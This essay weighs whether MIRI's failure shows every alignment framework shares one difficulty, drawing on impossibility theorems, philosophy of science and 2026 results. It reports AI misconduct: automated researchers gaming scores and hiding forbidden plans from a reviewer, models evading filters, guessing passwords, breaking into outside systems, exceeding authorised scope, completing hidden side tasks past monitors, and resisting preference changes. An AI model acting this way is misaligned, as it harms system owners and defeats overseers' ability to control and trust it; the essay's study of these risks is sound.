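Yudkowsky traces practically all of the danger to the lack of a second chance. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right. They can experiment on weaker systems, but he expects many problems to appear only in stronger ones. One such problem is a system that behaves well to fool its developers. If we knew nothing else, we might guess that this problem would appear about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, so about half of them would appear only after systems had begun to deceive.

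Christiano agrees that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but he thinks they can still learn from earlier failures. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the later problems, and if they succeed, they can then study those problems. He concludes that these later, hidden problems hardly affect the overall odds. The weakness in his argument is that researchers may think they have solved deception when they have solved it only in weak systems.

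Christiano also concedes to Yudkowsky that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, and that companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment. Researchers may then learn a great deal from experiments while companies push ahead regardless. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

Kosoy takes a position between them. She thinks experiments are valuable, especially when researchers have a theory for interpreting the results and extending them to stronger systems, but that this theory is mostly missing. In her view, slow progress in theory is bad news for prosaic alignment too, because it leaves researchers there with results they can't safely extrapolate.

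### How short is the time?

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. If the most powerful developers held back, that would only postpone the deadline. MIRI (2024) wrote that AGI could well be only a few years away, and that it no longer seemed likely to take 30 years or more.

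Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that the world will probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable in years, not decades. But he expects AI to help with alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also greatly speed up alignment research, partly because people find it much easier to check an idea than to come up with one. Kosoy agrees about checking, but doubts that both kinds of research will speed up equally, because it may be much easier to specify a precise objective for capabilities research than for alignment research, and therefore easier to train AI to do capabilities research.

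Kosoy also expects AGI later than either of them does, because she thinks current systems lack several key human abilities. But she thinks the last stretch could go very fast. Christiano once modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², in which the rate of progress equals the square of the level already reached. This growth is smooth but becomes infinite at a definite date. Kosoy suggests using two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, and taking whichever is higher.

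Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary curve becomes infinite in year 20. The self-improvement curve starts lower but grows four times as fast at any given level, and it catches up in year 10. The level doesn't jump at that point, but the growth rate quadruples. The remaining ten years shrink to two and a half, so growth becomes infinite midway through year 12.

"Time is short" can mean that the whole wait for dangerous AI is short, or only that its last stretch is. A slow theoretical programme mainly needs a long wait, while prosaic researchers who hope to learn from each generation of systems need a long last stretch, because that is when the systems they test resemble the dangerous ones. If Kosoy is right about the length of both, agent foundations gains time and prosaic alignment loses some of its most useful time.

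### Limits of the problem, or limits of MIRI's concepts?

A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy suspected that MIRI had mistaken the limits of its own concepts for the limits of the problem. Physicists' concepts held them back in the late 1800s, when they spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space and time. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, twenty failed approaches are little more evidence that the problem itself is hard than one would be.

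The complaint applies most directly to Soares's survey, because he sorts plans by whether they deal with the sharp left turn. A researcher who doubts that there will be one then seems to be avoiding the problem. Soares replies that denying a problem exists doesn't solve it, which is true, but no solution is needed if the denial is correct.

Kosoy shares many of MIRI's concepts but rejects its conclusion. She is pessimistic about prosaic alignment for her own reasons. One hope in that field is that people can supervise a powerful system by splitting its work into small steps and checking each one. This works for a formal proof, which a reader can verify line by line. But to judge a long informal argument, a reader may first have to learn the ideas it introduces, and nobody can learn those from one small piece. Kosoy thinks Christiano treats formal proof as a model of reasoning in general,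 a mistake she also sees in much of MIRI's research. If she is right, the flaw the two frameworks share is in their methods, not in alignment itself. She is hopeful about her own agenda, which she expects to solve some of the problems that defeated MIRI.

Yudkowsky's answer to her was that he doesn't expect a solution on paper to work either.

### What follows if one grants the premises?

Suppose another framework has a 2% chance of success if all five premises are true, and a 40% chance if they aren't. Someone who is 95% sure of the premises gives it a 3.9% chance. Suppose also that MIRI's attempt was 99% likely to fail if the premises are true and, because it was so small, 90% likely to fail even if they aren't. Learning of the failure lowers this person's estimate from 3.9% to 3.7%. Someone who gives the premises only a 20% chance goes from 32.4% to 31.8%. The two disagree by about 28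 percentage points both before and after they hear of the failure. Someone who accepts the premises can therefore be pessimistic about every framework without knowing anything about MIRI's record, which supports very little pessimism for someone who rejects them.

It is hard to be highly confident that all five premises are true. If someone is 90% sure of each and the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 59%, which gives the other framework a chance of nearly 18%. The real figure for all five could be higher, because the premises tend to be true or false together. If the claim about the sharp left turn is true, for example, current plans are more likely to miss the main difficulty. The argument can also hold if one premise is false. Yudkowsky thinks that either a deadline with unlimited retries or a single attempt with unlimited time would be enough to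 threaten humanity.

Christiano's other premise is that only one of the hopes for alignment has to work out. Soares accepts this reasoning. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even though he expected each agenda to fail. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 63%. But if there were an 80% chance that a shared difficulty makes them all fail, and each had a 5% chance otherwise, the chance that at least one succeeds would be only 20%. Each agenda would still have a 1% chance overall, and adding more agendas couldn't raise the combined chance above 20%. Christiano's hope and Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore both depend heavily on how much of the difficulty is shared.

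### When is a failed attempt evidence for a premise?

Yudkowsky uses MIRI's record once in *AGI Ruin*, citing the failed search for a corrigibility formula to support the claim that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. The search was more likely to fail if the claim is true, so the failure supports the claim at least slightly, and the reasoning is not circular. The strength of that support depends on how likely a search of that size was to fail even if the claim is false, and Christiano thinks failure was very likely.

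A failed search for a formula supports the claim that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning only if a successful search would have counted against it. Suppose someone was 80% sure of the conflict and gave the search a 30% chance of success. If the failure raises their confidence to 85%, a success would have had to lower it to about 68%, because the two confidence levels, weighted by the chances of failure and success, must average 80%.

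A result can support a view only if the opposite result would count against it. Soares follows this rule in one case. He says his view doesn't predict that language models will find ethical questions harder to answer than other questions, so he doesn't treat their good answers as evidence against it. Bad answers therefore wouldn't be evidence for it either. The rule also applies to the experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. If that counts in favour of MIRI's view, a comparable model that accepts such changes has to count at least a little against it.

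The reasoning is circular if it uses MIRI's failure to support a premise needed to interpret that failure. Suppose a critic says that MIRI's failure shows how hard the central difficulty is for everyone. When asked why other frameworks face the same difficulty, the critic answers that MIRI worked on alignment and got stuck on this difficulty. That answer assumes that whatever stopped MIRI would stop everyone else. The claim that the field has made no real progress also risks being circular if only work on the problems MIRI considers central counts as real progress.

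An argument can also count the same failure twice. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from having worked on alignment. If so, MIRI's failures have already raised the probability of the premises, and nobody can count them again as a separate reason for the conclusion. Soares doesn't seem to rely on his own failure in this way. He wrote that he had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and "wasn't all that good at it".

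The best evidence for a shared difficulty would come from researchers who don't hold MIRI's premises and run into the same obstacle in their own work. The overlap between ARC's list and Yudkowsky's is a modest example. Christiano mentioned it to show that others were already making more careful arguments than Yudkowsky's, but it also suggests that at least some of the difficulties on Yudkowsky's list aren't specific to MIRI's way of thinking.

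## Has an obstacle been proved that covers more than one framework?

When researchers in different frameworks run into the same obstacle, that is some evidence that the obstacle is general. A proof would be much better evidence. A theorem that rules out every method of a certain kind holds no matter how many people have tried such methods or how skilled they were, and it also covers versions that nobody has tried yet. MIRI has no proof of its claim that every framework shares one central difficulty. But other fields have produced theorems about whole classes of methods, and several researchers have proposed candidates for similar theorems about alignment.

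### How complexity theorists ruled out classes of proof

P versus NP is the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. It is easy to check a school timetable for clashes, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a clash-free one when one exists. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

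In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay explained why the usual methods of proof had failed. Many of these methods have one program simulate another step by step, without examining how either works inside. Suppose every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of some fixed kind in a single step. The simulation still works, because the first program can pass the other's questions on to the oracle. So a proof of this kind that P and NP differ would also show that they differ no matter which oracle programs can consult.

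Baker, Gill and Solovay found an oracle so powerful that finding an answer becomes as easy as checking one, so P and NP coincide. They also found an oracle that keeps P and NP apart. A later example of the second kind is a huge list of random bits that programs can read only one at a time. Suppose the question is whether the first billion or so bits contain 30 ones in a row. A program told where to look can check by reading 30 bits, but a program that has to search may need to read tens of millions. A proof method that works the same way with every oracle therefore can't show that P and NP differ, or that they are equal. Theorists call this the relativisation barrier.

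The barrier covered almost every technique that complexity theorists had at the time, but it also showed what a successful proof would have to do differently. In the 1980s many theorists turned to methods that examine the inner workings of circuits. Razborov and Rudich later found a barrier there too. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) explains their argument that "natural" proofs, a class that includes many of these methods, can't establish strong limits on any circuits rich enough to implement cryptography. The argument relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, so it would fail if someone broke the cryptography.

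Another technique, arithmetisation, turns logical formulas into polynomials. It gets round relativisation and led to several celebrated theorems. But Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetisation alone won't settle many of the remaining questions, a limit known as the algebrisation barrier. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) summarises their result, and *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) extends the barrier.

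It can be hard to tell which methods a barrier covers, even when the definitions are exact. In *Barriers to snarky blogging*, Aaronson gave his intuition that the algebrisation barrier covers roughly the relativising techniques plus those that turn formulas into polynomials. He admitted that the barrier also covers some results outside this description, and that whether it covers two famous theorems depends on how programs are allowed to consult the oracle.

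### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a kind of artificial neural network, in 1957. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proves that restricted networks of this kind can't do certain simple-looking tasks. One is parity, or telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, parity is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is on when exactly one input is on.

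The perceptron has weights a and b, and it switches on when its weighted total exceeds a threshold t. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the perceptron must stay off, so t can't be negative. When only one input is on, the perceptron must switch on, so a and b must each exceed t. Then a + b exceeds 2t, and therefore also t. But a + b is the total when both inputs are on, when the perceptron must stay off. No choice of weights and threshold meets all these conditions, so training can't find one.

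An extra layer lets the network compute XOR. An "or" unit with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 switches on if at least one input is on. An "and" unit with the same weights and a threshold of 1.5 switches on only if both are. An output unit with a weight of 1 on the "or" unit, a weight of −1 on the "and" unit and a threshold of 0.5 then switches on when exactly one input is on, as XOR requires. The proof doesn't apply to this network because the output no longer depends on a weighted sum of the original inputs.

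Minsky and Papert also expected networks with more layers to be a dead end, but they didn't prove it. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, calls this judgement the weakest point of their case. David Block, who replied for Rosenblatt's side in 1970, complained that they had taken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Their expectation wasn't unreasonable, because nobody yet had a good way to train several layers, and the right weights are no use if training can't find them. Back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, provided a way in the 1980s.

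Many people nevertheless read the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Papert (1988), who acknowledged that he was not neutral, blamed a scientific culture that favoured global judgements. He said that more than half of the book was favourable to perceptrons.

Olazaran's interviews suggest that the funding was already running out when the book appeared, though the book is also often said to have ended it. Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research told him that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before then. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, but had already chosen symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Two other research groups had given up neural networks before 1969. Growth in American science funding had slowed from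 about 1965, and an amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 restricted its support to research with direct military relevance. One of Rosenblatt's colleagues blamed this amendment for the loss of his grants.

So the book was probably the last cause and not the main one. Olazaran assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, which inclines him towards social explanations, but the order of events doesn't depend on that assumption. In a later article, he argues that the official story, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from the process that made symbolic AI an established and legitimate approach.

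In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. This no-alternatives argument was weak because few people were still looking for alternatives. Research on neural networks revived in the 1980s, and today's leading AI systems are built on them.

### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

In alignment, the clearest theorem of this kind concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which means learning people's goals by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An AI can observe only the actions.

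Suppose Anna eats a biscuit every afternoon. She may like biscuits and act sensibly, or hate them and always do the opposite of what she wants. She may also want nothing and eat out of habit. All these explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for longer won't help us tell them apart. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

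A mistake could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function for which the AI does at least half as badly as it could. If the worst possible mistake would leave Anna 100 points worse off, the AI can't rule out leaving her 50 points worse off.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program already determines the behaviour, so a few extra lines can turn it into a program for one of the silly explanations, such as a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero. The silly explanation is therefore never much longer than the correct one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves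 the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish what Anna wants from the exact opposite.

The theorem assumes a programming language in which these changes are short to write. One could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but only if one already knew the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the silly ones. They support this partly with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

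The result applies to any framework that would learn human values from behaviour guided only by a preference for simplicity, whether the learner is a neural network or an idealised agent on paper. It doesn't cover attempts to understand a network's internal workings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback learns from people's choices between two answers, which are behaviour, but its designers also assume that those choices roughly reflect what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. They see "no reason for despair", because people make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree.

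A developer can get round the theorem by adding assumptions of this kind, but the assumptions have to be good. For example, a reward model that treats all human errors as random will learn the wrong preferences whenever people make the same mistake repeatedly.

### Is alignment undecidable?

Other arguments concern checking whether a finished system is aligned. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no procedure can decide this for an arbitrary AI model. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it.

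*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it is aligned. Suppose a checker could do this. For any program X and any input, one could write a new program that first runs X on that input. If X finishes, the new program answers its user as some known aligned program would. If X never finishes, the new program never answers. If a silent program counts as not aligned, the checker will approve the new program exactly when X finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish, so the checker can't exist. If a silent program counts as aligned, the same argument works with a known misaligned program in place of the aligned one.

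Rice's theorem applies to every framework, but it rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, which none of them needs. Developers only need to know about the system they have built, and they can choose to build one that is easier to check. Programmers have proved many particular programs correct despite Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that a system's architecture should guarantee alignment, instead of developers imposing it on an arbitrary model afterwards, and that the system should always stop after finitely many steps.

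Strictly speaking, even a network trained in the usual way falls outside the theorem if its size, running time and input length are all limited, because somebody could in principle test it on every input. This is infeasible in practice. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. How much work a check takes therefore matters more than whether it is possible in principle.

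### Complexity barriers to alignment

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) estimates the work needed for people and AI systems to agree. They exchange messages about tasks, each with its own objective, until their estimates for every objective are very likely to be close to each other. The participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and report honestly, but they may start with different priors. Nayebi treats this as a best case, so anything inefficient here should be even less efficient in practice.

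Nayebi proves that, for one person, one AI and one task, a number of messages proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²) is enough to reach agreement. D is the number of states the task can be in, ε is the largest acceptable disagreement, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If describing the task's state takes 40 yes-or-no facts, D is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the other term is only 10,000. If the person and the AI shared a prior, an earlier result of Aaronson's would give 1/(δε²), or 1,000, however many states there were. These figures leave out constant factors.

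The trillion messages are an upper bound, so far fewer might be enough. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes from it that no protocol can avoid heavy communication when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Nayebi finds that participants with limited computing power and noisy messages can still reach agreement, but with a further exponential slowdown.

Nayebi's framework covers several alignment methods as special cases, including debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a person's reward function while working alongside them. But a lower bound for a general problem needn't hold for each special case. Nayebi notes that one version of debate needs only polynomially many messages, and that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes a common prior, the assumption that removed the trillion from the earlier example.

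Developers can also avoid the barrier by requiring less agreement. Nayebi suggests keeping the space of tasks small or finding coordination methods that scale better. A developer who mainly wants an AI to accept shutdown and refuse to help build weapons has two objectives rather than exponentially many, although each may still be hard to specify.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes broader claims. Its five "pillars of impossibility" are that developers can't find an aligned system, check one, learn one from data or store one, and that training makes things worse. It also offers a theorem that no alignment technique works for every system, but that would not rule out a technique for a particular system. Another proof, which uses topology, applies to real networks only if they satisfy its axioms.

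None of these results covers alignment methods as broadly as the relativisation barrier covered methods for resolving P versus NP. Baker, Gill and Solovay could prove a theorem about nearly all the existing methods because those methods shared a precisely defined feature. Nobody has defined "prosaic alignment", or even "aligned", that precisely. The alignment theorems so far either cover a class of methods much narrower than a framework or rule out a goal much more ambitious than anyone needs. They are good reasons to distrust a plan that depends on pure observation or perfect checking, but they barely change the odds for other plans. A proof that covered whole frameworks would probably need the kind of definitions that agent foundations researchers are looking for, so slow progress in agent foundations may also delay any proof that the other frameworks can't work.

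### Judging a framework without a proof

Without such a proof, people have to judge a framework by its record. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to do this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its members won't give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. For example, if a planet strays from the orbit that Newton's laws predict, astronomers keep the laws and look for another body whose gravity is disturbing it.

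Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the programme was progressive, meaning that its successive theories predict new facts that its rivals don't, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which appeared 72 years later. A degenerating programme makes no new predictions, or makes ones that keep failing. Lakatos gave the example of Marxists, who he said explained away their failed predictions.

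Suppose developers train a model not to deceive its users, and it still does. They blame careless raters and predict that more careful ones will halve the rate of deception. If that happens, their explanation was good. If it doesn't, and they spend years blaming one thing after another, their programme is degenerating, although nobody has proved that it can't work.

The test is harder to apply to agent foundations, because most of its results are definitions and theorems. An amendment by Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar may help. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Zahar counted this in the theory's favour because Einstein had not designed the theory to explain the oddity. Similarly, a concept in agent foundations could earn credit by solving a problem that its inventors weren't working on. Logical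 induction arguably earns this credit, because a single condition about trading profits implies many other properties of good reasoning. A formula for corrigibility that repairs one flaw and introduces another does not.

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating research programme can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme that explained group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that later generations scored much higher than earlier generations of the same populations. Heredity couldn't explain this, and the environmental programme overtook the hereditary one.

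Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, used such recoveries to object to Lakatos's standard, first in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He argued that if scientists and funders must abandon degenerating programmes, they will destroy some that would have recovered, but if they may continue them, the standard is hardly different from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone, and that scientists could stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. This reply concedes a good deal to Feyerabend, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes the problem as still open.

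The objection is less of a problem for a funder, who doesn't need a general rule about when to give up. A funder can cut a degenerating programme from fifty people to five, which preserves some of the expertise in case the programme recovers. Whether even five are worth paying for depends on how often such programmes recover and how long recovery takes. Famous recoveries are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people seldom write about the programmes that never recovered. Neural networks took well over a decade to recover after *Perceptrons*, and a stalled alignment framework may not have that long.

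## What do recent results in prosaic alignment show about the premises?

Since nobody has a proof that covers whole frameworks, the record of prosaic work is some of the best evidence on Yudkowsky's premises. The inference from one framework to others can also start from prosaic results. If prosaic researchers keep succeeding, the difficulty that MIRI thinks every framework shares may not exist, while continued failure may be evidence that it does.

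When a new model behaves well, people may conclude only that this model behaves well, that the same method will work on stronger models, or that the central difficulty is absent because alignment generalises as far as capabilities do. Tests of the model itself can support the first conclusion. The second requires tests on stronger models, and neither kind of test establishes the third. Even a great deal of good behaviour from today's models is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he expects the trouble in systems strong enough to hide their motives or act on them.

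### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report one of the clearest recent successes. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them repair ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

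For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score based on three to five public tests. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed on each test, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, even if it closed 60% on the others. The rules barred copying answers from a stronger model, and a separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

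For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up under Petri, an automated audit designed to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Training against only one test did not produce gains that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the automated method, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

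In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The data set that produced this score had only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

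Both optimists and pessimists could have predicted these results. Christiano wrote in 2022 that early powerful systems would probably learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in larger projects, and repairing a measurable failure is one of those small tasks. Yudkowsky worries about tasks where people can't recognise a bad output or can't tolerate even one, whereas here a test identified the bad outputs and none of them did harm.

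The experiment is therefore good evidence that automated methods can improve particular models, and some evidence that the methods carry over to moderately larger ones. Most of the target models had between two and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest had seven billion, so a model 4.7 times as large is still small. The automated researchers also made progress on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they did so by training on those models directly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a very capable system would keep the goal its developers intended.

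The automated researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a failure came from cheating. The flagged cases can be read as evidence that the monitor worked, but nobody can count the cheating it missed, and Chen and colleagues concede that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

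### Is alignment research speeding up as much as AI research?

Christiano expected alignment research to be speeding up greatly by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, and that doubling may be close. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic has maintained that its own measures don't show a sustained doubling due to AI, but Mowshowitz thinks no one can be confident of that given METR's estimate.

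The results of Chen and colleagues show that some alignment research can speed up a great deal. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid their human participants $150. In the discussion of a 2026 reassessment of *AGI Ruin*, one participant argued that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research, partly because many safety experiments need little computing power, which allows more attempts. Another replied that these were not central examples of the work needed to align superintelligent systems.

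METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, give the second participant some support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports METR's finding that the model was especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success. It remained below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgment, an open-ended research task and a set of conceptual arguments. If the unsolved part of alignment is mostly conceptual, AI may be speeding up a different part of the research.

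Chen and colleagues have a related worry that alignment may keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Their automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Kosoy had predicted a similar imbalance for much the same reason.

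AI companies can give alignment research some more time by delaying training. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to raise its alignment standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said that no safety incident had prompted it. The delay could last longer if he isn't satisfied by January. The delay counts a little against the premise that developers will press ahead whatever the state of alignment, but about six weeks is very little time for a theoretical programme that Soares thought would take a century at its old pace.

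### What does a "low" risk rating measure?

Anthropic also publishes an overall judgment of the risk from misalignment in its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In July 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). By September, the rating had risen one step to "low".

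Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the July model, calls it the company's most aligned model yet on an automated audit. Internal monitoring still caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs checked. In one case, an unfinished version accidentally lost access to a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the model did such things to finish the user's task, and found no sign of an independent goal.

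This is good evidence that Opus 5 usually behaves well, but the rating measures how much risk it poses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that the known misalignment would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remains. The risk from a model can therefore be low because it is well aligned, because it is bad at hiding what it does, or because people are watching it closely.

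A pessimist can accept a low rating that rests partly on the model's weakness, because that argument loses force as models become more capable, unless safeguards improve as fast. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment, which is close to Soares's sharp left turn. So the low rating does not show that the central difficulty is absent, and Anthropic does not use it that way.

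Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show how closely matched models and safeguards can be. A stronger monitor made up for the model's greater skill at avoiding detection in only one of two settings. Anthropic used a test called LinuxArena, which measures how often a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 did this 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had succeeded up to 15% of the time against the older monitor. Against the newer one, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing first and 22% of the time when it answered without written reasoning.

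Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2 but complained that judgments at the margin remain "a function of vibes". He notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the August report's method but agreed that the risk was low. Agreement from an outside evaluator is reassuring, although METR too was judging present models.

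### What do the incidents show?

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outsiders' real computer systems three times. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and a contractor's mistake had left them connected to the internet.

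Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests, though there the testers had connected the model on purpose.

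In a letter to the US Congress, which it later walked back, Anthropic called the incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they broke into them. There may be an innocent explanation, since the models were taking part in exercises about attacking computers and may have thought that the real ones were part of the exercise.

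These incidents fit what both pessimists and optimists would have predicted. A pessimist who shares MIRI's intuition about safeguards would have expected incidents like these. An optimist would also have expected mistakes, but limited ones that people could find and learn from. The incidents count against the claim that these models always behave well, and they provide some evidence that the models had become better at reaching goals than at respecting limits. They don't rule out that better training could fix this.

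In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An optimist can say that the tests found the fault before release, as Christiano's picture of gradual correction requires. A pessimist can say that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, so methods that seemed good enough for one model were apparently not good enough for the next. The episode is probably stronger evidence against methods carrying over to stronger models than Opus 5's good behaviour is for it, because it concerns a step from one model to its successor.

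### Can developers get there in small steps?

The 2026 reassessment argues that developers can handle such steps because they can improve their techniques after each new model. It adds that AI companies already use their models heavily for research and have seen no sudden leap in capability. Today's coding agents also let users change their instructions halfway through a task, without the resistance that MIRI's simple models of corrigibility predict. The reassessment's author was surprised to be so much more impressed by Christiano's record than by Yudkowsky's.

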